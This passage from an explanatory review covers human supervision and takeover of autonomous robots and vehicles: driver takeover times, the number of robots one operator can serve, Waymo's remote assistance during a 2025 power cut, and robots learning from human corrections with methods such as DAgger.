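The agent had four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the person ordered every step, such as entering a room or picking up a block. At the second, one command could cover several steps. At the third, the person named a color to find or deliver, and the agent chose where to look. At the highest, the agent did everything after a single command. It reported when it had finished a task, but never what it had seen or planned to do next. The researchers left this out deliberately to see what happens when designers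 add autonomy without helping partners coordinate.

As autonomy increased, participants found the agent less demanding to manage but were less aware of what it was doing. At the highest level, the person and the agent sometimes wasted effort by carrying blocks of the same color, and the agent blocked the person's way into rooms far more often. People lost five of their ten lost blocks at this level. 63% of participants thought the team did best at the third level, and only 17% chose the highest.

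The evidence that the team performed worse is weak. Average completion time was shortest at a level below the highest, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues note that the highest level wasn't the fastest for 83% of participants, but with four levels, 75% would be expected by chance, a difference of about two people out of 24. The experiment shows that coordination got worse, but not that the whole task took longer. Duplicated work took up about 30 seconds, while completion times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, so a real effect would have been hard to detect.

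Nobody had to take over from this agent because it never failed. If it had failed at the highest level of autonomy, people would have taken over with the poorest understanding of what it was doing. A fifth condition that kept this level of autonomy but displayed the agent's current block and next room would have shown whether the autonomy or the missing information caused the problem.

### How long drivers take

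Automated driving has by far the most measurements of takeover time. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 people in a simulated self-driving car that occasionally asked them to take control. None of the requests was urgent. Drivers reading a newspaper responded more slowly than those watching the system, and their times varied more.

The range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds comes from this experiment. The simulated car was travelling at 70 miles per hour, so it would have covered about 60 metres during the fastest response and 800 during the slowest. Stanton argues in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that designers should allow for the full range of times, not just the average.

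The slowest time doesn't show how that driver would respond in an emergency, because there was no reason to hurry. But the experiment may understate the problem, because the car prompted a change of control every 30 to 45 seconds and drivers never had a long quiet stretch in which to become complacent. Someone who had been reading for an hour could well have taken longer.

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles on takeovers in cars. They cited a 2019 meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases by Zhang and colleagues, in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They also calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers recorded by four car manufacturers, whose drivers were probably better prepared than ordinary ones.

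Takeover times are also skewed, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones, so a car that allows only the average time would give a large minority of drivers too little time. Researchers often allow seven seconds. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer. Across ten studies, they found that drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and that the total times the studies recommended included an average buffer of 6 seconds. But eight of the ten recommended the longest time they had tested, or longer, so the 6 seconds may mostly reflect what researchers chose to test. Drivers who are warned far too early may also take the request for a false alarm.

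These figures cover only part of a takeover. The review measures from the car's request for help to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. This excludes the time it would take to notice the problem without an alarm, and the driver may not yet fully understand the situation when the measurement ends. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues that the review cites, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic, while a phone conversation added at most 0.4 seconds. Having more to take in seems to have slowed them more than talking did. A robot operator without an alarm also has to notice the failure, so driving studies probably understate how long a robot would wait for a takeover.

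### Why a stuck robot is more forgiving

A stuck robot stays where it is while its operator works out what is wrong, whereas a car keeps moving. If the operator needs 25 seconds to start helping, the team loses 25 seconds of searching. The operator can spend some of that time looking at the map or replaying the camera feed, which reduces the risk of a hasty wrong decision. The robot may also free itself in the meantime.

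The exceptions are robots that are still in danger after they stop, such as one slipping down a slope, and robots that block others. A search robot stuck in the only tunnel holds up every robot behind it, and a driverless taxi stopped at a junction can hold up a whole street.

### How many robots can one person serve?

Crandall's thesis *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems* (2003), supervised by Goodrich, developed a way to measure the effects of neglect that Goodrich and colleagues had sketched in 2001. Forty people guided simulated robots through environments of varying complexity, using three control schemes that ranged from teleoperation to scripted control.

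Two quantities from this line of work give a rough limit on the size of a team. Neglect tolerance (NT) is how long a robot works well unattended. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person must then attend to it before it can be left alone again. While one robot is working unattended, the operator can serve NT / IT others. Adding the first robot gives

N = NT / IT + 1

If a robot works well for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one person can serve 60 / 20 + 1 = 4 robots. The operator spends 20 seconds on each and returns to the first after 80 seconds, just as its 60 unattended seconds run out. A teleoperated robot has a neglect tolerance close to zero, so the formula gives one robot per person.

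This upper limit is too high for actual staffing because the operator in the example is busy every second, with no time to check reports or talk to a team leader. The basic formula also leaves out the time a robot spends waiting for attention. Gartenberg and colleagues explain that later versions include waits that occur because the operator hasn't noticed the robot or is busy with another one. If such waits add 10 seconds to each interaction, the limit falls to 60 / 30 + 1 = 3.

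### When several robots fail together

The formula also assumes that robots need help one at a time. If all four in the example fail at once, the first gets help immediately and the others wait 20, 40 and 60 seconds, for a total of 120 seconds of lost work that the formula leaves out.

Robots may have to wait for help even if they don't all fail at exactly the same moment. Suppose the averages stay at 60 and 20 seconds, but individual times vary randomly and both follow an exponential distribution. A standard queueing calculation then gives an average wait of about 21 seconds before help begins. On average, only 2.4 of the four robots are working unattended at any time, compared with 3 under perfect turn-taking. The operator is still idle about a fifth of the time, because sometimes no robot needs help and at other times several do.

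Failures also tend to cluster, because robots in one team often share the same software, radio network and terrain. Scheduling rules can cause clusters too. In Siwek and Świetlicka's simulation, the hospital software tended to send out robots when the job queue was long, which was also when staff were busy.

When requests pile up, the order in which the operator answers them matters. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) notes that if every question takes equally long and no agent can make progress without an answer, it is best to answer the most important question first. A robot blocking three others should therefore usually get help before one stuck in an empty side tunnel, even if the blocking robot asked later.

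A second person can also share the operator's workload. Genua and colleagues tested their software for assigning failures with 20 people, who worked in pairs of one remote operator and one person in the room. Whoever was assigned a failure had to pause their own task. The task took significantly less time when the software chose between the two people adaptively.

### One supervisor and 200 robots

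A person can supervise far more robots than the formula allows if the robots keep doing something useful while they wait. Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, gave people 200 simulated robots and ten minutes to find five missing hikers. At 20 seconds per robot, a supervisor would have time for only 30.

The robots looked for the hikers and for items from their backpacks, and the supervisor had to decide which finds were relevant. The researchers compared three arrangements:

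- Under robot-initiative control, the supervisor only classified the finds. The robots chose where to search, and some of them searched more closely around each confirmed backpack item.
- Under human-initiative control, only the supervisor could change how independently the robots worked. Robots sent to search an area stopped when they had finished it and waited for instructions.
- Under mixed-initiative control, the supervisor could send robots anywhere, but they also responded to confirmed items and chose a new area themselves when they had nothing to do.

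In the first experiment, with 12 people, the arrangement did not significantly change how many hikers they found. The researchers then made the robots slower and worse at spotting things, so that good human guidance would matter more, and ran a second experiment with 18 people.

| Second experiment | Robot-initiative | Human-initiative | Mixed-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikers found | Fewest | Joint most | Joint most |
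| Estimated probability of success | Lowest | Second | Highest (about 57%) |
| Ground covered | Almost 90% | Under 55% | 63% |
| Time robots stood idle | None | 18% | None |
| Average time to classify a find (simulator steps) | 163 | 923 | 550 |

Mixed-initiative control did best overall, though it beat human-initiative control by less than it beat robot-initiative control. It tied with human-initiative control on hikers found, the most direct measure of success, but had a higher probability of success, which the researchers calculated from where the robots had searched and how likely they were to spot someone there. It also left the supervisor with less to manage.

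Poor handovers left robots idle under human-initiative control, because supervisors were sometimes too busy to give a robot a new job, didn't notice that it had finished, or couldn't find it on the screen. Under mixed-initiative control, a neglected robot kept searching. Supervisors still wasted some of the robots' time by sending them long distances when others were closer.

Hardin and Goodrich name two conditions for mixed initiative to work with large teams. The robots must usually be able to make progress without waiting for a person, and the interface must let the supervisor quickly understand and change what several robots are doing. They also conclude that the robots and the supervisor need complementary abilities. In their study, the robots covered ground systematically while the person picked promising areas.

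These conditions are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them by removing one at a time. The results are good evidence for letting robots carry on while their supervisor is busy. But the robots never got stuck or broke down, so the results don't show how well one person could rescue many failing robots.

### Supervising fleets in 2025 and 2026

Driverless taxis are now a real test of one person helping many vehicles. According to *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or roughly 43 vehicles per person. The assistants answer requests from the cars but don't watch them continuously. The car decides whether to use the advice, so these are interventions, not takeovers. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo says that an interaction usually lasts only seconds and that the cars resolve most requests before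 anyone answers.

If each request took 10 seconds of an assistant's time (an invented figure) and each car could drive for seven minutes between requests, the formula would allow 43 cars per assistant. If all 43 asked for help at once, the last would wait seven minutes.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and some cars held up traffic while they waited for an answer. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says that more than 1,500 of the cars stalled and that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance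 for 40 minutes.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. Some of the stalled cars were also blocking each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that helping each car separately from a remote location may not work well in such a jam, because one car may have to move before another can.

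Waymo responded partly by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests. This increases neglect tolerance when many cars would otherwise send requests at once. Hiring more assistants would also help, but if a company hired enough for the worst hour of the year, most of them would be idle the rest of the time.

Other companies rely on the vehicle stopping safely if nobody answers. Aurora (2026) says its driverless trucks would then make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This is sensible for one truck, but the San Francisco power cut showed that many vehicles stopping at once can be dangerous for other people.

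Nobody outside these companies can calculate how many vehicles one assistant can safely serve. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that all seven companies it asked refused to say how often people help their vehicles. The report also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Pressure to clear a backlog could also cause errors if assistants answer before they understand the scene.

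Robots that work indoors may need help less often. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robot arms practising tasks such as handling a test tube would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. By the formula, one person could serve between 33 and 118 such robots. But the estimate extrapolates from a single robot, and the paper warns that averages don't limit how many alerts arrive together or how long robots wait.

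Future teams may be larger still. In *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) expect that a factory may run hundreds of humanoid robots at one site, and they list accountable human oversight as an open problem. If each intervention took a minute, one person could serve 300 robots only if each worked for about five hours without help. An operator is also most likely to stop paying attention during long gaps like that.

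Companies disagree about how long someone can do this work well. Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks. At May Mobility, another driverless vehicle company, shifts last less than eight hours and include a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Comparing assistants' speed and accuracy early and late in these shifts would be a simple way to measure how standing ready affects their performance.

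## Do takeovers make the robot perform better later?

A takeover can rescue the current task, and a recording of it can train the robot to avoid or repair the same error later. The training effect is often large. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm practised inserting a RAM card into a computer. When a person corrected it during practice, it succeeded in all 100 test trials. Without corrections it succeeded in 48, even though it started with about ten times as many demonstrations. It is less clear that an hour of corrections helps the robot more than an hour of demonstrations, because part of that hour is spent watching the robot until it goes wrong.

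A takeover does not by itself make the robot perform better later. An operator who drives a stuck robot through a narrow gap may save the mission, but the robot will be no better at the next gap unless someone retrains its software on a recording of the takeover.

### Why good demonstrations are not enough

In the simplest kind of imitation learning, a person performs a task many times and software learns to predict what the person would do in each situation. The result is a policy, which turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Skilled people seldom get into trouble, so their demonstrations contain few examples of recovery. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a recovery in only 3.68% of episodes in a sample from DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations. A robot that drifts slightly to one side of a cup is therefore in a situation unfamiliar from its training,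 which makes it more likely to move wrongly and drift further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analysed how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs at most 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert at a rate ε in the situations the expert visits. In the worst case, the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by

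T²ε

The limit has one factor of T because the robot can make its first mistake at any step, and another because that mistake can spoil all the remaining steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is 10 for 100 steps and 40 for 200 steps.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), lets the policy act and asks the expert for the right action in each situation it reaches. The software adds these answers to the original demonstrations, retrains the policy on everything and repeats the process. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has a worst-case extra cost of about

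uTε

plus an amount that doesn't grow with the length of the task. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on. If u is 5 and the error rate is again 0.1%, the part that grows is 0.5 for 100 steps and 1 for 200.

The improvement depends on mistakes being repairable. If one wrong move can break the object, u may be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. The two error rates also aren't quite comparable, because DAgger's covers the situations the robot gets itself into, which may be harder to learn than those the expert reaches.

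### From answering questions to taking over

DAgger is awkward for human experts. They must either give steering commands that the vehicle ignores, or share control with a policy that takes over at random. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the person decide when to take control ("HG" stands for "human-gated"). The policy drives until the person sees it getting into danger. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the person's actions during takeovers go into the training data. Much of the later work on learning from takeovers follows this procedure, although the DAgger guarantee doesn't automatically cover it. The guarantee assumes that an expert action is available for every situation the policy reaches, but here the person gives none until they take over.

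Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car weaving between stationary vehicles. Each method started with a policy trained on 10,000 recorded actions and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, human-gated takeovers led to faster and steadier learning than either DAgger or additional ordinary demonstrations. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the policy trained with takeovers never crashed or left the road during the test. The DAgger policy crashed once and left the road once, and the policy trained only on demonstrations crashed once and left the road six times. These counts are very small, and Kelly and colleagues treat the results only as a reason for further tests.

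The takeovers also helped identify situations where the policy was more likely to crash. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the software recorded how much they disagreed whenever the person stepped in. In simulation, the policy crashed 12 times as often when it started in situations where the networks disagreed more than they typically did at a takeover. A robot could use that level of disagreement as a threshold for asking for help.

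### One round of correction

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, give a detailed recent version of the procedure. Their robot has two arms with 20-joint hands, and its policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They started with 200 demonstrations of each task, all involving a marker pen. A round of correction then went as follows:

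1. The robot attempts the task while its software remembers the last five seconds.
2. If the operator expects a failure, they send the robot back to a moment within those five seconds, before the error grew.
3. The operator matches their hand pose to the robot's on a screen. The software then shifts gradually from the robot's last hand command to the operator's over two seconds.
4. The operator finishes the task, and the software stores the correction.
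5. After 50 corrections, the researchers retrain the policy, drawing half of each training batch from the new corrections and half from older data.

The weighting in the last step matters because there are few corrections. With 50 new episodes and 200 old ones of similar length, the policy is trained on each new episode about four times as often as each old one.

Matching the operator's hand to the robot's before recording keeps misleading movements out of the data. If the operator's hand is open and the robot's is closed, the first second of the recording may show only the operator lining the two up, and the robot would learn to copy that. Rewinding can move the robot's arms back but cannot undo the turning of a pen between its fingers, so Zhu and colleagues collected no corrections for their in-hand rotation task.

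### Are corrections better than more demonstrations?

Robots often improve a lot after training on takeovers. In *Recova*, average success rose from 23.8% to 77.5% without the robot's separate recovery skills. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) reports that average progress through two tasks, folding a box and hanging a jacket, rose from 6.8% to 50.7% after one round of corrections and 79.8% after two. But extra data of any kind tends to help, so these figures don't show that corrections were the best use of the operator's time.

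Zhu and colleagues compared corrections with additional demonstrations, keeping the total number of episodes equal. In all four tasks that allowed takeovers, policies trained on 200 demonstrations and 50 or 100 corrections did better than policies trained on 250 or 300 demonstrations. In the hardest task, passing a pen from one hand to the other, success rose from 10% to 65% after the first 50 corrections and to 70% after the next 50. Each test had only 20 trials, so the rise from 65% to 70% was one additional success.

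However, Zhu and colleagues estimate that 100 corrections take 3.9 hours of labor, including watching and resetting the robot, while 100 demonstrations take 2.0 hours. For a team that pays by the hour, the fair comparison is therefore between 100 corrections and about 195 demonstrations.

*TimelyDAgger* (2026) makes a closer comparison in a simulated drawer-opening task. An expert took over at one of six fixed moments, and each policy was trained on the same amount of expert action. The trained policies succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% when the expert had taken over at step 80. An immediate takeover is much like an ordinary demonstration, so this is good evidence that a robot can learn more from the same amount of expert data if it gets into difficulty before the expert takes over.

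Hu and colleagues changed what people do during a takeover. The operator first moves the robot back to a familiar position, then completes the current part of the task, and the episode ends. Moving back makes no immediate progress, but it teaches the robot to try again. If each attempt at a step succeeds 60% of the time and failures are independent, the robot has a 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% chance of succeeding within three attempts.

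Hu and colleagues' robot hung a shirt on a hanger in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on five hours of data, including the initial demonstrations. Earlier work on a similar task used about 89 hours of demonstrations to reach 75%. The robots and policies were different, so the takeovers may not explain the whole gap. In a more direct test on their own robot, Hu and colleagues found that their method needed no more than half as much human data as full demonstrations and performed better than ordinary human-gated corrections. But they didn't count the robot's unaided successes as human data, and somebody presumably had to supervise those too.

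### Learning by practice as well as imitation

A robot that only imitates a person also copies the person's hesitations and mistakes. Reinforcement learning can improve on the person's examples because it rewards results. In Luo and colleagues' system, a person gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, then supervises while the robot practises and takes over when it gets stuck or is about to fail. The software adds the person's actions during takeovers to both the demonstration data and the practice data. Each training batch draws equally from the two sets, which gives these corrections extra weight.

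Two of their tasks allow a comparison of corrections with demonstrations under both kinds of learning.

| Successes in 100 trials | RAM card | Car dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 200 demonstrations | 12 | 35 |
| Imitation with corrections | 29 | 41 |
| Reinforcement learning, 200 demonstrations | 48 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning with corrections | 100 | 100 |

Corrections helped reinforcement learning far more than imitation, whose six-point gain on the dashboard task could be due to chance. Both methods used the same number of practice episodes and roughly the same number of takeovers. Across the ten single tasks where both received corrections, imitation had an average success rate of 54%, compared with 100% for reinforcement learning.

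Corrections probably took more human time than the demonstrations. At about ten seconds each, 200 demonstrations of the RAM task take roughly half an hour of operating the robot, while training with corrections took an hour and a half with a person supervising. But another hour of demonstrations probably would not have closed the gap on the dashboard task, where reinforcement learning without corrections never succeeded.

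Takeovers aren't always necessary for a robot to improve. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a large VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence on box assembly. In each of two rounds, they collected 600 attempts without help and 360 with takeovers. Their software estimated how much each action helped and labelled it positive or negative, but labelled every human correction positive. After the second round, the robot assembled about twice as many boxes per hour. The study had no box-assembly condition without takeovers, so it is unknown how much they contributed to the gain. But on folding T-shirts and shorts, the same method raised output by 50% without any corrections. Amin and colleagues regard corrections as a way to fix large mistakes, not to refine details such as speed.

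Corrections may be most useful for getting a weak robot to the point where it can learn from practice. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely helped policies that succeeded less than about 20% of the time. Their policy for passing the pen succeeded in only 10% of trials before takeovers raised that to 70%. Reinforcement learning then brought it to 20 successes in 20 trials, using 150 more episodes and about 1.8 hours of labor.

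### Late and clumsy corrections

People often take over only once progress has slowed, as they did in *Q-OIL*, which can be well after the mistake that caused the slowdown. Suppose a robot grips a cup off-center and drops it three seconds later, and the operator takes over at the drop. The recording of the takeover shows how to pick up a fallen cup, but not how to grip it properly in the first place.

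Late takeovers can significantly harm the policy a robot learns from them, according to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026). An earlier method by Spencer and colleagues treated the moments just before a takeover as situations to avoid. If the person reacts late, the mistake may have happened earlier, so the software has to search for it in a longer stretch of the run, much of which may have been fine. Zhu and colleagues' five-second rewind is simpler, but it works only if the operator notices the mistake within five seconds and the objects can be put back.

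A robot trained on a recording of the whole run might also learn the actions that led to the error. Kelly and colleagues avoided this by keeping only the human's actions. But in *Pixel-UMI*, training on complete corrected runs worked better than training on the interventions alone, with average progress of 79.8% after two rounds, compared with 69.8%. This is probably because the robot did most things right before the takeover, and those good actions helped more than the mistakes hurt. Keeping complete runs could easily become the worse choice if operators took over later or the robot made more mistakes.

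The human's correction may also be poor. *ROVE* (2026) notes that humanoid robots are especially hard to take over smoothly, and that a policy can learn an operator's hesitant or wrong movements. Its method learns to estimate the value of actions from data of mixed quality, instead of treating every correction as expert advice. *BEE* (2026) notes that people may correct a movement consistently in one direction but vary in another. Its software stays close to the human where corrections agree and allows more freedom where they don't. Its average success rate across four tasks was 91.2%, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement learning methods given the same amount of practice data.

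The best way to correct a robot also depends on how it learns. Zhu and colleagues had operators finish the task because their policy learned by imitating the recording. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly giving long corrections that end in success, especially early in training, because their software then overestimates how well the robot is doing. They found short, specific corrections worked better, with the robot left to explore the rest of the time.

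### Fewer errors, fewer lessons

As the robot improves, the operator must watch more attempts to make each new correction. A robot that fails in half its attempts gives the operator about 50 errors to correct in 100 attempts, but one that fails in 5% takes 1,000 attempts to produce as many. In *Recova*, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of a task with mahjong tiles, and in none of seven in the fourth. Seven episodes are too few to show that the errors had stopped, since a robot that needed help in a third of episodes would still complete seven in a row without help about one time in 17.

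Having one person supervise several robots could reduce labor costs. *Recova* reports that in a 14-minute session with four robot stations, human control took up 11% of the combined station time, about six minutes in total.

Software can also provide some of the corrections. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes IntervenGen, which generates extra corrective examples from a few human takeovers. *TILDE* (2026) replaces the human with a stronger "teacher" policy that detects trouble and takes over. In a dishcloth-folding task, 60 episodes with the automatic teacher produced about as good a policy as 30 with human takeovers. Across the tasks, collecting each usable episode was 1.5 to 2 times as fast with the automatic teacher, so the total time for folding was probably similar or slightly longer, but nobody had to stand by. This method requires a policy that can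 already handle the robot's mistakes.

### Choosing who should make the next attempt

A robot can also save human effort by learning which attempts to leave to a person. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, treat this as a choice before each attempt. A human demonstration costs 1 unit of effort, and a failure that someone has to clear up costs 5. Their software assumes that the human always succeeds and scores the robot's own controller as

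5 × (1 − p − ασ)

where p is the robot's estimated chance of success from that starting position, σ is the uncertainty of the estimate, and α sets how willing the system is to experiment. Whoever has the lower score makes the attempt. With α at 1, a 70% chance of success and an uncertainty of 0.05 give the robot a score of 1.25, so the human does it. If the uncertainty is 0.2, the score falls to 0.5 and the robot tries, which also gives the software more information. The robot learns from the demonstrations and its own attempts, so it should need the human less over time.

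In simulated block pushing, this reduced the total cost to between 758 and 820 units, depending on α, compared with 934 to 1,029 when the human gave a fixed number of demonstrations first. In simulated navigation, the best fixed number of demonstrations did slightly better (349 against 358), though a team wouldn't know that number in advance.

Rigter and colleagues also tested both approaches on a real robot driving through a partly closed door, with one run of 400 attempts and 142 demonstrations for each. The robot failed 60 times when the software chose who should act and 75 times when all the demonstrations came first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These counts are calculated from total penalties of 442 and 517, which include 1 point for each demonstration and 5 for each failure.

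Choosing well which starting positions a human demonstrates can improve the training data. In block pushing with a limit of 120 demonstrations, the robot reached a high success rate sooner when the software made this choice. But the software chose before each attempt began, so it couldn't request a takeover halfway through. Rigter and colleagues planned to extend the method to sequences of choices and to human operators who sometimes make mistakes.
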